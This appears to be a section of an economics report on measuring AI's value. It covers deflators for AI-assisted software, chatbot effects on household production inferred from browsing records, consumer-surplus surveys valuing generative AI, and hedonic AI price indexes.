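| | First year | Second year, input-price deflator | Second year, corrected deflator |
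|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer hours | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Investment at current prices | £100,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Deflator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Real investment | £100,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 |
| AI fees | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Real value added | £100,000 | £50,000 | £90,000 |
| Real value added per hour | £50 | £50 | £90 |

With the input-price deflator, programmers' measured productivity stays at £50 an hour, just as the teachers' stayed at 20 crowns when the island's school adopted marking software. With the corrected deflator, it rises by 80 per cent. The table assumes that £10,000 buys the same amount of AI in both years, which leaves aside the problem of adjusting AI prices for quality.

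If the insurer uses the other 1,000 hours and another £10,000 of AI to write a second program, recorded investment rises to £120,000. The corrected deflator converts that to £200,000, twice the first year's figure. That figure is right if the second program is as useful as the first. If nobody uses the second program, the corrected figure overstates the gain more than the uncorrected one does. If the insurer doesn't need more software, it may hire fewer programmers instead, perhaps cutting back on young ones first.

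Statisticians would need to know what the same program costs with and without AI to build the corrected deflator. Cost per line would be a poor substitute. If AI wrote the claims program in twice as many lines, the cost per line would fall by 70 per cent, and real investment in that one program would appear to be £200,000.

METR's trials came closer to measuring the right thing because they timed similar tasks with and without AI, but their results are too uncertain to use in a deflator. For the ten returning developers, the time per task with AI could have been between 38 per cent shorter and 9 per cent longer. Leaving aside AI fees, a deflator based on that range would value the software the insurer got for £50,000 of programmers' pay at between about £46,000 and £81,000 in the first year's prices.

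## Chatbots in unpaid household tasks

Statisticians record the cost of software that a company writes for its own use, but they count nothing in GDP when a family fills in its own tax return. Chatbots may matter a good deal for this kind of unpaid work. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a US survey from late 2024 in which 33.7 per cent of respondents had used generative AI outside work, while 26.4 per cent of those with jobs had used it at work.

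### What a household account counts

By convention, GDP includes goods that people make for themselves, such as vegetables that a farmer grows and eats, but leaves out most services they provide for themselves. A home-cooked dinner has no market price, and estimating one for every unpaid task would add a very large sum to figures that governments use to forecast taxes and jobs.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) estimates the value of unpaid services in a supplementary (satellite) account. The account includes a task if the household could have delegated it to someone else, which economists call the third-person test. Cooking passes this test, but watching television and studying do not, because no one can do them on another person's behalf.

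BEA's *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts* (2019) values hours of unpaid household work at replacement cost, using the wage of a general-purpose domestic worker, and adds the services of durable goods such as cookers and cars. *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics* (Bridgman, 2026) puts household production on this basis at 16 per cent of an extended version of US GDP in 2024. Household management, which covers paperwork, maintenance and gardening, accounted for 18 per cent of the household total.

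Bridgman leaves personal computers out of the durable goods because people also use them for fun. A chatbot can therefore change the account only by changing how many hours people spend on each task.

The main alternative to replacement cost is opportunity cost, the wage the person gives up by not doing paid work. By this measure, an hour of ironing is worth more when a surgeon does it than when a cleaner does, even if the cleaner irons better. It also assumes that people could do paid work in that hour, but few employees can do so at nine in the evening.

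### The same tax return in less time

Suppose a woman who earns $40 an hour spends ten hours a year on her family's tax return. If a chatbot explains the forms, she finishes an equally good return in four hours. A domestic worker would earn $15 an hour, and a tax preparer would charge $250 for the same return.

| Method of valuing the return | Without a chatbot (10 hours) | With a chatbot (4 hours) |
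|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost, at $15 an hour | $150 | $60 |
| Opportunity cost, at $40 an hour | $400 | $160 |
| Price of the same return from a preparer | $250 | $250 |

As with the island's family care, both methods that value hours show output falling, here by 60 per cent. The account's total stays at $150 if she spends the other six hours cooking, but drops by $90 if she spends them watching television.

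Valuing the finished return avoids the problem, but time-use surveys record hours, not completed tasks. Another option is to keep valuing hours but correct the deflator. *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) proposes a unit-cost index for what households produce for themselves, with Facebook as its main case. In this example, the labour cost of one return has fallen by 60 per cent, so dividing $60 by a deflator of 0.4 restores real output to $150. As with in-house software, this correction requires timing the same task with and without AI.

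### Browsing on home computers

Blank and colleagues looked for evidence of such time savings in the browsing records of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. The records come from Comscore, which offers people incentives such as free software to let it track the websites they visit on their home computers. For their main results, they compared the browsing of 42,886 households in 2024 with their browsing in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

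A language model sorted the 160,000 most visited sites by purpose. Google, Amazon and school platforms count as productive, Facebook and the streaming site Twitch as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. By the end of 2024, 16.3 per cent of households had opened ChatGPT on a home computer at least once. The share was 20.3 per cent among high-income households and 13.3 per cent among low-income ones, and the gap had widened over the year.

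In a simple comparison, productive browsing grew about 71 per cent more in households that took up ChatGPT than in those that did not, and leisure browsing grew about 48 per cent more. This does not show how much of these differences ChatGPT caused, because other changes in a household could affect both ChatGPT use and browsing. For example, someone who loses a job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites.

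To get around this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, as in the study of Japanese robot subsidies. For each site, a language model listed the five main activities and judged which of them ChatGPT could help with or replace. A household's exposure is the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites where at least four of the five activities qualified, such as Wikipedia, the study site Quizlet and the job site Indeed. Average exposure was 10.7 per cent. Because exposure is based on 2021 browsing, a job loss in 2024 cannot have affected it.

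The researchers compared households of similar age and income in the same region, and adjusted for the broad types of site they visited. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation (a typical difference between households) went with a rise of 2.5 percentage points in ChatGPT use and about 3.8 per cent more leisure browsing. Dividing the rise in leisure browsing by the rise in ChatGPT use, as in the robot study, gives the estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT:

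0.038 ÷ 0.025 = 1.5, or about 150 log points

The exact estimate of 151 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm) means that leisure browsing rose to about 4.5 times its level without ChatGPT. The published figures imply a 95 per cent range from 1.1 times to more than 18 times. Productive browsing, which includes time on ChatGPT itself, showed no clear change, but the range runs from a fall of around 60 per cent to almost a tripling, which is too wide to conclude that it was unchanged.

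The records also show that in half-hours that included a visit to ChatGPT, people spent 80 per cent of their browsing time on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than similar non-users did at the same times. Education sites and writing tools were especially common. This supports the idea that people used ChatGPT mainly for chores and study, although the researchers could not see what anyone typed. Much of this use would not count as household production in BEA's account, because studying and looking for a job fail the third-person test. A student who has ChatGPT write an essay also saves time but may learn less.

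### From browsing time to efficiency

Browsing records show how long people spend on a site but not what they get done. To estimate efficiency, Blank and colleagues use a model in which a household divides its time online between productive tasks and leisure. The more time the household already spends on either, the less it gains from spending more. If the value of doing more productive tasks falls quickly, households that become faster at them spend less time on them and more on leisure.

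The model requires an estimate of how browsing would have changed if ChatGPT had made nothing more efficient. To get this, the researchers studied rainy periods, when people spend more time online. A 10 per cent increase in total browsing raised productive browsing by about 9.3 per cent and leisure browsing by about 13.7 per cent. In logs, productive browsing therefore grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing.

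For ChatGPT, this ratio implies that a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should have come with a rise of 102 log points in productive browsing (0.68 × 151). The estimated rise was 1 log point. In the model, the gap of 101 log points reflects greater efficiency. People got more done in the time they already spent, so they did not need extra time. The gap corresponds to an efficiency gain of 176 per cent.

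The lower figure, 76 per cent, assumes that ChatGPT also improves leisure, by half as much as it improves productive tasks. It also depends on how quickly extra time online loses its value. The researchers set the parameter for this at 0.9, the midpoint of the range they consider plausible. Other combinations in the same range give gains from 1 to 176 per cent.

| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
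| 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT by late 2024 | Browsing records |
| 3.8% more leisure browsing per standard deviation of exposure | Browsing records, adjusted for differences between households |
| Leisure browsing 4.5 times as high with ChatGPT | The same records, assuming that exposure matters only through ChatGPT |
| Productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient | The model, with no data on completed tasks |

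The last row is also easy to misread. The 76 to 176 per cent is what the paper calls a scaled gain, but the researchers then compare it with workplace studies that measured ordinary time savings. In the formula behind it, δ is the actual gain in efficiency and η shows how readily households can use more of the productive output:

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 1.01

With the researchers' preferred parameter, η is about 0.84, so ln(1 + δ) is about 6.3 and people complete productive tasks more than 500 times as fast. The lower end of the range corresponds to a speedup of about 32 times. Every combination of assumptions in the paper implies a speedup of at least 23 times, which would reduce an hour of shopping, searching and homework to under three minutes. The researchers' example of a large saving is a plumbing question that once took 20 to 30 minutes of browsing and now takes under two with ChatGPT.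 A saving of that size is plausible for a question about a leaking tap, but not as an average across productive tasks.

### Testing the leisure estimate

The model starts from the leisure estimate, so if that estimate is too high, the efficiency gain will be too. We have several reasons to think that 4.5 times is too high. Among low-income households the estimate is 4.53 in logs, or about 93 times. By that estimate, someone in that group who used to browse for fun for 15 minutes a day would now do so for more than 23 hours. Assuming they browsed as much as everyone else, households that had used ChatGPT spent only about 2.5 per cent of their browsing time on it in late 2024.

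It is also unclear where the extra leisure time came from. Blank and colleagues describe it as time that ChatGPT freed from productive tasks, but time on those tasks did not clearly fall, and total browsing rose. The additional hours on the computer must have come largely from activities the records don't cover, perhaps television, phone use, sleep or time with other people.

The instrument is valid only if exposure in 2021 affected later changes in browsing solely through ChatGPT. In support of this assumption, more exposed households showed no unusual trend in the year before the release, and their leisure browsing grew mainly in 2024, when their use of ChatGPT also rose sharply. But many of the most exposed sites were for schoolwork. A teenager who used Quizlet in 2021 might have left school by 2024 and used the same computer for games, with or without ChatGPT.

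Even a small effect of this kind would noticeably change the estimate, because the method divides by 0.025, which multiplies any error by 40. If higher exposure coincided with 2 per cent more leisure browsing for unrelated reasons, that would account for about half of the estimate.

The lack of data on phone use causes a similar problem. If exposed households were also more likely to use ChatGPT on a phone, or to use another chatbot, the true difference in AI use was greater than 2.5 percentage points and the effect per user was smaller. If people moved their shopping from a computer to a phone, recorded productive browsing would fall even though shopping took as long as before.

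More leisure browsing may not be a gain. The model treats it as one because it assumes that people choose what is best for them. Korean office workers also seem to have taken some of their saved time as leisure. A parent who finishes the paperwork early may well enjoy an hour of games, but she could have meant to spend that hour asleep. The share of time on search sites fell by about 18 percentage points, so people probably used ChatGPT to replace some searching and reading. The browsing evidence is too weak to put a value on the time saved.

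### Output-saving technical change

Economists usually model technology as raising total factor productivity (TFP) in production. In *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*, Hulten and Nakamura (2017) add a second effect, in which better information can help people get more out of the same purchases. They build on Kelvin Lancaster's idea that people value goods for what they can make by combining them, much as ingredients, company and a pleasant room make a dinner party. Hulten and Nakamura call this second effect output-saving technical change, because people need less output to be equally well off.

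In their simplest version, the two routes add up:

growth in well-being = θ + growth in output per worker

Here θ is the rate at which people get better at turning purchases into what they want. If output per worker does not change and θ is 1 per cent, well-being grows by 1 per cent, but that growth does not appear in GDP. To express this in money, Hulten and Nakamura add to GDP the amount by which people could cut their spending and still be as well off as before. They call the total "expanded GDP".

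θ is hard to estimate because nobody can observe well-being directly. Researchers have to estimate it indirectly, for example by surveying people about how much money they would accept to give up a chatbot. Those amounts already include the chatbot's benefits at home. In a VoxEU column, Hulten and Nakamura suggest an experimental satellite account for innovation, which could include tentative estimates without changing GDP.

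The concept fits chatbots imperfectly because it covers improvements that cost nothing to provide, and chatbots are expensive to develop and run. The economy's gain from a free chatbot is therefore the household's gain minus what the chatbot's owner spends to provide it.

### Replacing a tax preparer

Suppose a second family pays a preparer $250 for its tax return and spends one hour collecting documents. The next year it uses a free chatbot instead and does the whole return itself in four hours. The family values its time at $40 an hour, while the household account again uses $15.

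In the last column of the table, the chatbot wrongly tells the family they can claim a deduction. When the tax office objects, the family spends five more hours on the problem and pays an accountant $300 to correct the return.

| | Paid preparer | Chatbot, correct advice | Chatbot, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees, counted in GDP | $250 | $0 | $300 |
| Family's hours | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Household output, at $15 an hour | $15 | $60 | $135 |
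| GDP plus household output | $265 | $60 | $435 |
| Cost to the family, with time at $40 an hour | $290 | $160 | $660 |

If the chatbot's advice is correct, the family is $130 better off, but GDP falls by $250. Counting the family's three extra hours in the household account offsets only $45 of that fall. The preparer, like the island's translator, has lost income, in this case $250, so the switch may bring no net gain at first. GDP returns to its old level once the preparer finds equally valuable work and the family spends its $250 on something else, such as dental treatment. In this example, output-saving change means that the family ends up with both the tax return and the treatment.

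When the chatbot's advice is wrong, the family is $370 worse off than with the preparer, yet GDP and the extended total are both at their highest. Even if the preparer never made mistakes, the chatbot would save families money on average as long as fewer than about one in four of its returns went wrong (the $130 saved by not using the preparer, divided by the $500 cost of a mistake).

Hulten and Nakamura point out that what people buy from an expert often differs from the result they want. A patient pays for a doctor's advice, but her health afterward also depends on how ill she was and what she does next. The same applies to a chatbot's advice, and the result may take years to appear. A family that misses a tax credit because of a chatbot may never find out. The family's browsing records would show a task finished quickly, and in a survey the family might say the chatbot had been a great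 help.

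## What chatbots are worth to the people who use them

Offering people money to give up chatbots measures the value of chatbots more directly than studying browsing records does. This method put the value of generative AI to its American users in March 2026 at $172 billion a year, beyond what they paid for it. The true figure could be half as large or much larger, because the estimate depends on a small group of people who turned down the highest offer.

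### Adding free products to GDP

*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) proposes a companion to GDP that adds what new and free products are worth to households (the B stands for benefits). The paper applies the measure to Facebook.

To value Facebook, researchers offered each of 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017 a single sum, between $1 and $1,000, to stay off the site for a month. They carried out one in every 200 choices, picked at random, and checked for 30 days that the people they paid stayed off Facebook, so participants had a reason to answer truthfully. The median willingness to accept (WTA), the sum at which half of users would give up Facebook, was about $42 a month, or $506 a year.

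The simpler of the two methods adds this compensation to GDP. For 202 million users it comes to $102 billion, which raises the 2017 total from $19.39 trillion to $19.49 trillion. The method adds nothing for 2003, when Facebook did not exist. Measured this way, the economy grew by 29.50 per cent after inflation over the 14 years instead of 28.82 per cent, or about 0.05 percentage points more a year.

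The other method uses a reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would want the product. Economists can treat a product that does not exist yet as if it cost that much, so that its launch counts as a price cut. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put Facebook's reservation price at $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,792 in 2017 dollars. Facebook has no actual price, so the $506 takes its place. The gain per user is a triangle, like the consumer surplus from the island's translator:

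½ × (2,792 − 506) = $1,143

Facebook is worth $231 billion to all its users combined. GDP in 2003 was about $15 trillion in 2017 dollars, so Facebook adds 1.5 percentage points to growth over the whole period, or 0.11 points a year.

The reservation price makes a large difference to the result, as these average growth rates from the paper show.

| Measure | Growth per year, 2003 to 2017 |
|---|---|
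| Official real GDP | 1.83% |
| GDP-B, adding compensation to income | 1.87% |
| GDP-B, reservation price of $780 | 1.84% |
| GDP-B, reservation price of $2,152 | 1.91% |
| GDP-B, reservation price of $8,126 | 2.20% |

(The differences from official GDP are slightly smaller than 0.05 and 0.11 points because these rates allow for compounding.)

The $780 figure comes from doubling the going price, a rule of thumb from research on a new variety of Cheerios. For the other two, the researchers fitted a straight line to the share of people who kept Facebook at each offer and extended it to the price where the share reached zero. The $8,126 figure uses all 12 offers. The $2,152 figure leaves out the $1 and $1,000 offers, because a few careless answers at the extremes can move the line a long way. Leaving them out is sensible, but the resulting line reaches zero at about $233 a month, even though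 more than a fifth of participants valued Facebook at over $1,000 a month. Facebook's contribution could be 0.01 points a year or 0.37, depending on which of these prices is right.

### One offer per person

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed American AI users in July 2025 and March 2026, and received 1,491 and 1,908 usable answers. They asked each person whether they would give up access to all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for one sum drawn at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Unlike in the Facebook experiment, nobody received the money or had to give anything up.

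Together, the answers show how the share of refusals falls as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these shares with a logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no answers. The median valuation is the offer at which the curve passes 50 per cent, and the mean is the area under the curve from zero to $500.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
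| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the mean multiplied by 12 months and by the number of users. Of the $56 billion increase, about $31 billion came from higher valuations, $19 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two.

*What is generative AI worth?*, a web page by Nguyen that tracks the estimates, adds a third survey from July 2026. Surplus had risen to $183 billion, but the average value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the whole increase came from new users. These users may have lowered the average even if existing users valued the product as much as before, because people who take up a product late often care less about it. The fall may also be chance, since an average that depends on so few large valuations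 can easily move by a few dollars between surveys.

The typical user does not value AI very highly. On the March curve, about 27 per cent of users would give up every AI tool for a month for $1. How often people use AI is the strongest predictor of their answers. The median for regular users is about $37 a month higher than for infrequent users. Using AI at work adds about $9.

For Facebook, the researchers multiplied the median valuation by the number of users, so that a few extreme answers could not distort the result. For AI they used the mean. With the median, the surplus would have been about $16 billion in March 2026 instead of $172 billion, and about $4 billion in July 2025. The mean is the right choice for a total, which has to include the people who care most, but it makes the result depend on extreme valuations, which are the hardest to measure.

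### What the $500 cap does

The curve has a simple formula. If m is the median and b shows how quickly people accept as the offer rises, then:

share keeping AI at price p = 1 ÷ (1 + (p/m)^b)

When p equals m, the share of users who refuse is one half. The paper does not report b, but its mean and median for March 2026 imply a value of about 0.41. At that value, the share falls very slowly as p rises. About 29 per cent of users would refuse $100, and 18 per cent would refuse $500.

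At high prices, each doubling of the offer cuts the share of refusals by only about a quarter. The part of the curve from $1,000 to $2,000 is twice as wide as the part from $500 to $1,000 and about three-quarters as high, so the area under it is about one and a half times as large. Each further doubling adds even more area, so the total grows without limit. Whenever b is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless the researchers cut off the curve at some price. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cut it off at $500 because that was their highest offer.

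The table shows what other stopping points would give. Apart from the $500 row, the dollar figures are extrapolated from the published mean and median and do not appear in the paper.

| Highest value counted | Share refusing that sum | Mean WTA per month | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 24% | about $65 | about $90 billion |
| $500 | 18% | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | 14% | about $200 | about $280 billion |
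| $2,000 | 11% | about $320 | about $450 billion |

The figures in the lower rows are probably too high. On the curve, 18 per cent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 per cent did so in the survey, so the curve overstates how many users value chatbots very highly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that their total may be too low, because people who refuse $500 might want much more. That is true if those people meant what they said. If the survey divided its offers evenly, about 270 people saw the $500 offer and about 33 refused it. Valuing 12 per cent of users' access at $500 each adds $60 to the mean, almost half of the $124.50. Some of the 33 may earn their living with AI and would lose far more than $500 without it. Others may have clicked "no" because they disliked the question or doubted they would receive the money. The survey took about three minutes, which was too short to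 distinguish these groups.

### Could missing surplus explain slow growth?

The estimated surplus grew by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026. US GDP is a little over $30 trillion, so the increase equals about 0.2 per cent of GDP. The full surplus of $183 billion equals about 0.6 per cent, but the increase is the figure to compare with economic growth. If users had gained $183 billion in both years, AI would have made them no better off in the second year than in the first.

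In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) applied this reasoning to an earlier wave of technology. US labour productivity grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only 1.3 per cent a year from 2005 to 2015. Some economists suspected that much of the slowdown was an illusion because official figures missed most of the benefits of smartphones, social networks and free online services, which were spreading quickly.

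Syverson calculated that without the productivity slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been at least $2.7 trillion higher, or $8,400 per person. To explain the gap, the uncounted benefits of digital products would have to be $8,400 per person higher than they were in 2004. Only the increase matters, because GDP also left out the considerable surplus people already enjoyed in 2004.

Syverson then updated other economists' estimates of the surplus from internet access to 2015. Most came to between $17 billion and $132 billion. The largest, which generously valued people's time online at the average after-tax wage, implied an increase of $842 billion since 2004, still less than a third of the missing output. The American Economic Association's *Is digital "dark matter" skewing our GDP statistics?* (2017) puts the estimates based on demand for broadband at a few hundred dollars per person.

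The later Facebook experiment used a different method but produced a similar result. It estimated $231 billion in value, all of it new since 2004, which covers less than a tenth of the gap. Using the reservation price of $8,126 would raise the estimate to about $1 trillion, more than any Syverson considered, and Facebook alone would then explain over a third of the slowdown.

Syverson also ran tests that do not require a value for the surplus. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, and it slowed no more in countries where more households had broadband. In official figures, the real value added of the digital industries rose by about $545 billion between 2004 and 2015, so the uncounted gain would have had to be five times that amount to explain the slowdown. If companies were paying staff to make products that they then gave away, the incomes people earned would exceed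 measured output. Incomes did exceed output, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from unusually high profits, while labour income fell.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) point out that errors in official price and output data can explain a productivity slowdown only if the errors have grown. They found considerable mismeasurement, especially of computer hardware and software, but no evidence that it had worsened since the early 2000s.

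By this test, AI's surplus is growing fast enough to matter but too slowly to hide a major change in productivity. An increase worth 0.2 per cent of GDP is about a seventh of the 1.5-point fall in annual productivity growth that Syverson studied. To offset a fall that large, the surplus would have to grow by about $450 billion every year.

### Whether people would take the money

People often ask for more money in a survey than they would insist on if the money were real. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this bias but reply that it probably affects every survey equally, so changes between surveys are more reliable than the levels. This argument holds only if the bias adds a fixed number of dollars. If people ask for twice what they would really accept, the estimated increase is also twice the true one.

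*Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) provides better support. It compared hypothetical answers with choices that had real consequences and found that the methods broadly agreed, but the real choices concerned Facebook. No one has yet published the same check for AI, and the 2026 paper lists it as future work.

People also ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, because their income limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use willingness to accept, the amount people would take to give up AI, because respondents already have AI and the relevant change is losing it. Economic theory supports this choice, but it produces a higher figure than willingness to pay would.

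Actual spending is much lower than the survey answers might suggest. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used card transactions by 174 million consumers and found that about 2.9 per cent paid for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all on plans costing $30 a month or less. On the survey curve, 40 per cent of users would refuse $30 to go without AI for a month. The two findings are compatible because people who decline to pay $20 can still use the free version. They are turning down a better chatbot, whereas the survey asked about having none at all.

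Egan and colleagues also found that consumers care much less about which AI service they use than about having one, which limits what any company can charge. This supports the claim in *What is Generative AI Worth?* that users receive most of the benefit. The paper's own evidence is weaker. It compares the surplus from March 2026 with $14.2 billion of worldwide revenue, a figure from a July 2025 forecast that is too old for this comparison.

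The card data also cast doubt on the survey's sample. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. A quarter of respondents had a paid AI subscription. If the same were true of all users, about 14 per cent of American adults would have one, almost five times the share in the card data. Employers pay for some subscriptions, which explains part of the difference, but the sample probably also contains too many enthusiasts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided overcounting users by taking the number of users from a separate survey, but this does not correct the average value per user, which depends strongly on how often people use AI.

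Multiplying a monthly value by 12 adds another error, though it is unclear whether this makes the annual figure too high or too low. The AI paper suggests that people might want more than 12 times as much to go without AI for a whole year. But the researchers found that a year of Facebook was worth only about ten times as much as a month. The same ratio for AI would reduce the $172 billion to about $144 billion.

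### Surplus on everything else

People get consumer surplus from almost everything they buy. A household that pays a few dollars a day for water would pay far more if it had to, and GDP excludes that surplus too. A total that adds the surplus from AI to GDP but not the surplus from water is hard to interpret.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are interested in growth, so they need to count only changes in surplus. They argue that the value of older unpaid activities, such as cooking and mowing the lawn, has probably changed much less than the value of digital products. That is reasonable for cooking, but researchers tend to choose products that have clearly improved, and the total will grow too fast unless someone also looks for products that have become worse. The GDP-B method adds another 0.63 percentage points a year to growth for improvements in smartphones, based on how participants in a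 Dutch university laboratory valued their phones' cameras. Together with Facebook, that would raise the US growth rate by about 40 per cent.

Comparisons with the past have the same problem. Radio and television also gave people large benefits for free, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure those benefits now. If GDP-B grows faster than GDP did in the 1950s, the reason may be only that nobody ran choice experiments then to value free goods.

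GDP-B does deal well with products that AI replaces. If the islanders switched from the translator to a free AI assistant, GDP-B would rise by only the net gain of 800 crowns, because the translator's lost income offsets the rest of the islanders' gain.

The survey is less good at measuring the value of AI at work. Almost half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and the question covered every AI tool they had. A freelance designer might refuse $500 to give up AI because it brings in $600 a month of extra business. That business is already in GDP, so adding the value she places on AI would count it twice. Planning family holidays with a chatbot doesn't create this problem, but respondents were not asked to value work and personal use separately.

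Another objection is that it is unclear who produces the surplus from a free website. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adopt an answer from Paul Schreyer, the OECD's chief statistician, that households produce it themselves by combining the free product with their own time and equipment to make leisure. This places the surplus in a supplementary account, alongside unpaid cooking and care, and leaves GDP unchanged.

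### Products people wish did not exist

All these estimates assume that a person who would have to be paid to give up a product is better off because the product exists. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can be wrong. As a product spreads, it can make life worse for people who don't use it, and some of them then start using it only to avoid being left out.

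The researchers tested this with more than 1,000 American college students, using offers that could have real consequences. They first asked how much each student would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Then they told students that they would ask others at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they asked students to value an arrangement in which they and all the other participants at their university deactivated together. The results come from a later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

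| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users, giving it up alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users, when others are asked to give it up too | $39 | $37 |
| Users, when everyone gives it up | −$24 | −$6 |
| Users and non-users, when everyone gives it up | −$43 | −$9 |

The negative figures mean that the average student would pay for the app to disappear from campus. A choice experiment like the one for Facebook would have measured only the value in the first row, which shows a large benefit.

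The result is clearer for TikTok, on which 60 per cent of users placed a negative value, than for Instagram, on which 46 per cent did. But when asked directly, only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, compared with 57 per cent of Instagram users. Students may not be typical, and giving up an app for a month is different from living in a world where nobody had invented it. Still, only 5 per cent of the students wanted to live without digital maps, which suggests that they were not simply complaining about technology.

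The AI surveys asked people only about giving up AI while others kept it. That is probably good enough for many purposes. A person who asks a chatbot how to descale a kettle is no better off if her neighbours can't do the same, so chatbots used this way are more like maps than TikTok in this respect. Seeking information was the most common use in the March survey, reported by 83 per cent of respondents.

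Schoolwork is different because pupils compete for grades and places. Chicago Booth, a business school, describes a study of parents who let their children use AI although they supported banning it in education. A fifth of them said they feared their children would fall behind. More than 70 per cent said AI would help their children in the short run but might harm them later. The researchers also found that parents would pay over 60 per cent more for AI tools if 80 per cent of their child's peers used them than if 20 per cent did.

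Job applications may work the same way. Suppose 100 people apply for one job, and AI improves every cover letter equally. An applicant who gave up AI while the others kept it would have a worse chance, so each might want $200 to go without it for a month. The survey method would count that as $20,000 of consumer surplus, although AI has not improved anyone's chance of getting the job.

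## The falling price of AI and its effect on measured output

Businesses pay for much of the AI they use, so statisticians can value it from sales instead of surveys. To turn those sales into a volume of output, they need a deflator, but AI improves so quickly that estimates of how fast its price is falling range from about 7 per cent to more than 90 per cent a year. Depending on the estimate, AI output is growing less than threefold or nearly fortyfold a year. The choice of estimate affects GDP much less, because most AI is an input to other products.

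### Matched-model and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index compares each product's price with its price a month earlier. A new product joins the comparison only in its second month, so the index never compares it with the products it replaces. A hedonic index uses a regression to separate the part of each price that is associated with quality from the part that changes over time.

Suppose an AI company sells two models to software developers, who pay per million tokens. In the second year, it replaces the more advanced model with one that is just as capable but cheaper.

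| Price per million tokens | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | $2 | $2 |
| Advanced model | $10 | Withdrawn |
| New model, as capable as the advanced one | Not yet on sale | $4 |

The matched-model index shows no change because only the basic model was on sale in both years. The price of advanced capability falls by 60 per cent, so a hedonic index that gives the two levels of capability equal weight falls by 37 per cent (the square root of 0.4 is 0.63).

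Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, applied both methods to the list prices that developers faced between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu measured quality with a single capability score for each model, estimated from its results on benchmarks (standard tests). The matched-model index fell by about 7 per cent a year and the hedonic index by about 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of 10 to 59 per cent. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole hedonic decline came from better models. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when capable new models arrived. Between January and July 2026 the hedonic index did not fall.

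The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices in its consumer price index using matched models without a hedonic adjustment, so the index would miss most of a decline like this.

### A better model for the same subscription

Subscriptions are harder to deflate than tokens. If a company charges $20 a month for its chatbot and replaces the underlying model with a better one, a matched-model index records no price change. It also records no change if the company cuts the number of questions a subscriber can ask, which amounts to a price rise. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot subscription, which could do far more in 2026 than at its launch in late 2023.

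Bontadini and colleagues think hedonic indexes are a poor fit for AI, which often improves in jumps that don't correspond to any one feature. A benchmark score describes the model, but a subscriber also pays for usage limits, speed and links to other software. Subscribers don't pay per token, so statisticians would also need to know how much each one uses the chatbot.

For models sold by the token, Bontadini and colleagues adjust for quality by dividing the price by a benchmark score. In their preliminary estimates, the price of leading models fell by 24.5 per cent a year between March 2023 and March 2026 without this adjustment and by 38.5 per cent with it. But the score's zero point is arbitrary. Dividing by the score treats a model that scores 150 as 15 per cent better than one that scores 130. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the differences between models unchanged but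 almost eliminate the adjustment.

### From electricity to spending

In *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey find a much steeper fall in prices and use it to estimate how much AI the United States produces. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and also works at the Anthropic Institute, and McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada.

They begin with projections of how much electricity AI data centres use. They use each chip type's power consumption and share of the total stock to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the hourly cost of renting a chip of that type. If a data centre used 1,000 kilowatt-hours and each chip and its share of the cooling drew one kilowatt, the chips ran for a total of 1,000 hours. At a rent of $2 an hour, the computing was worth $2,000.

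| Year | Value of AI computing ($ billion) | Computing power (equivalent to millions of Nvidia H100 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.9 | 1.09 |
| 2024 | 90.5 | 3.41 |
| 2025 | 219.2 | 10.7 |

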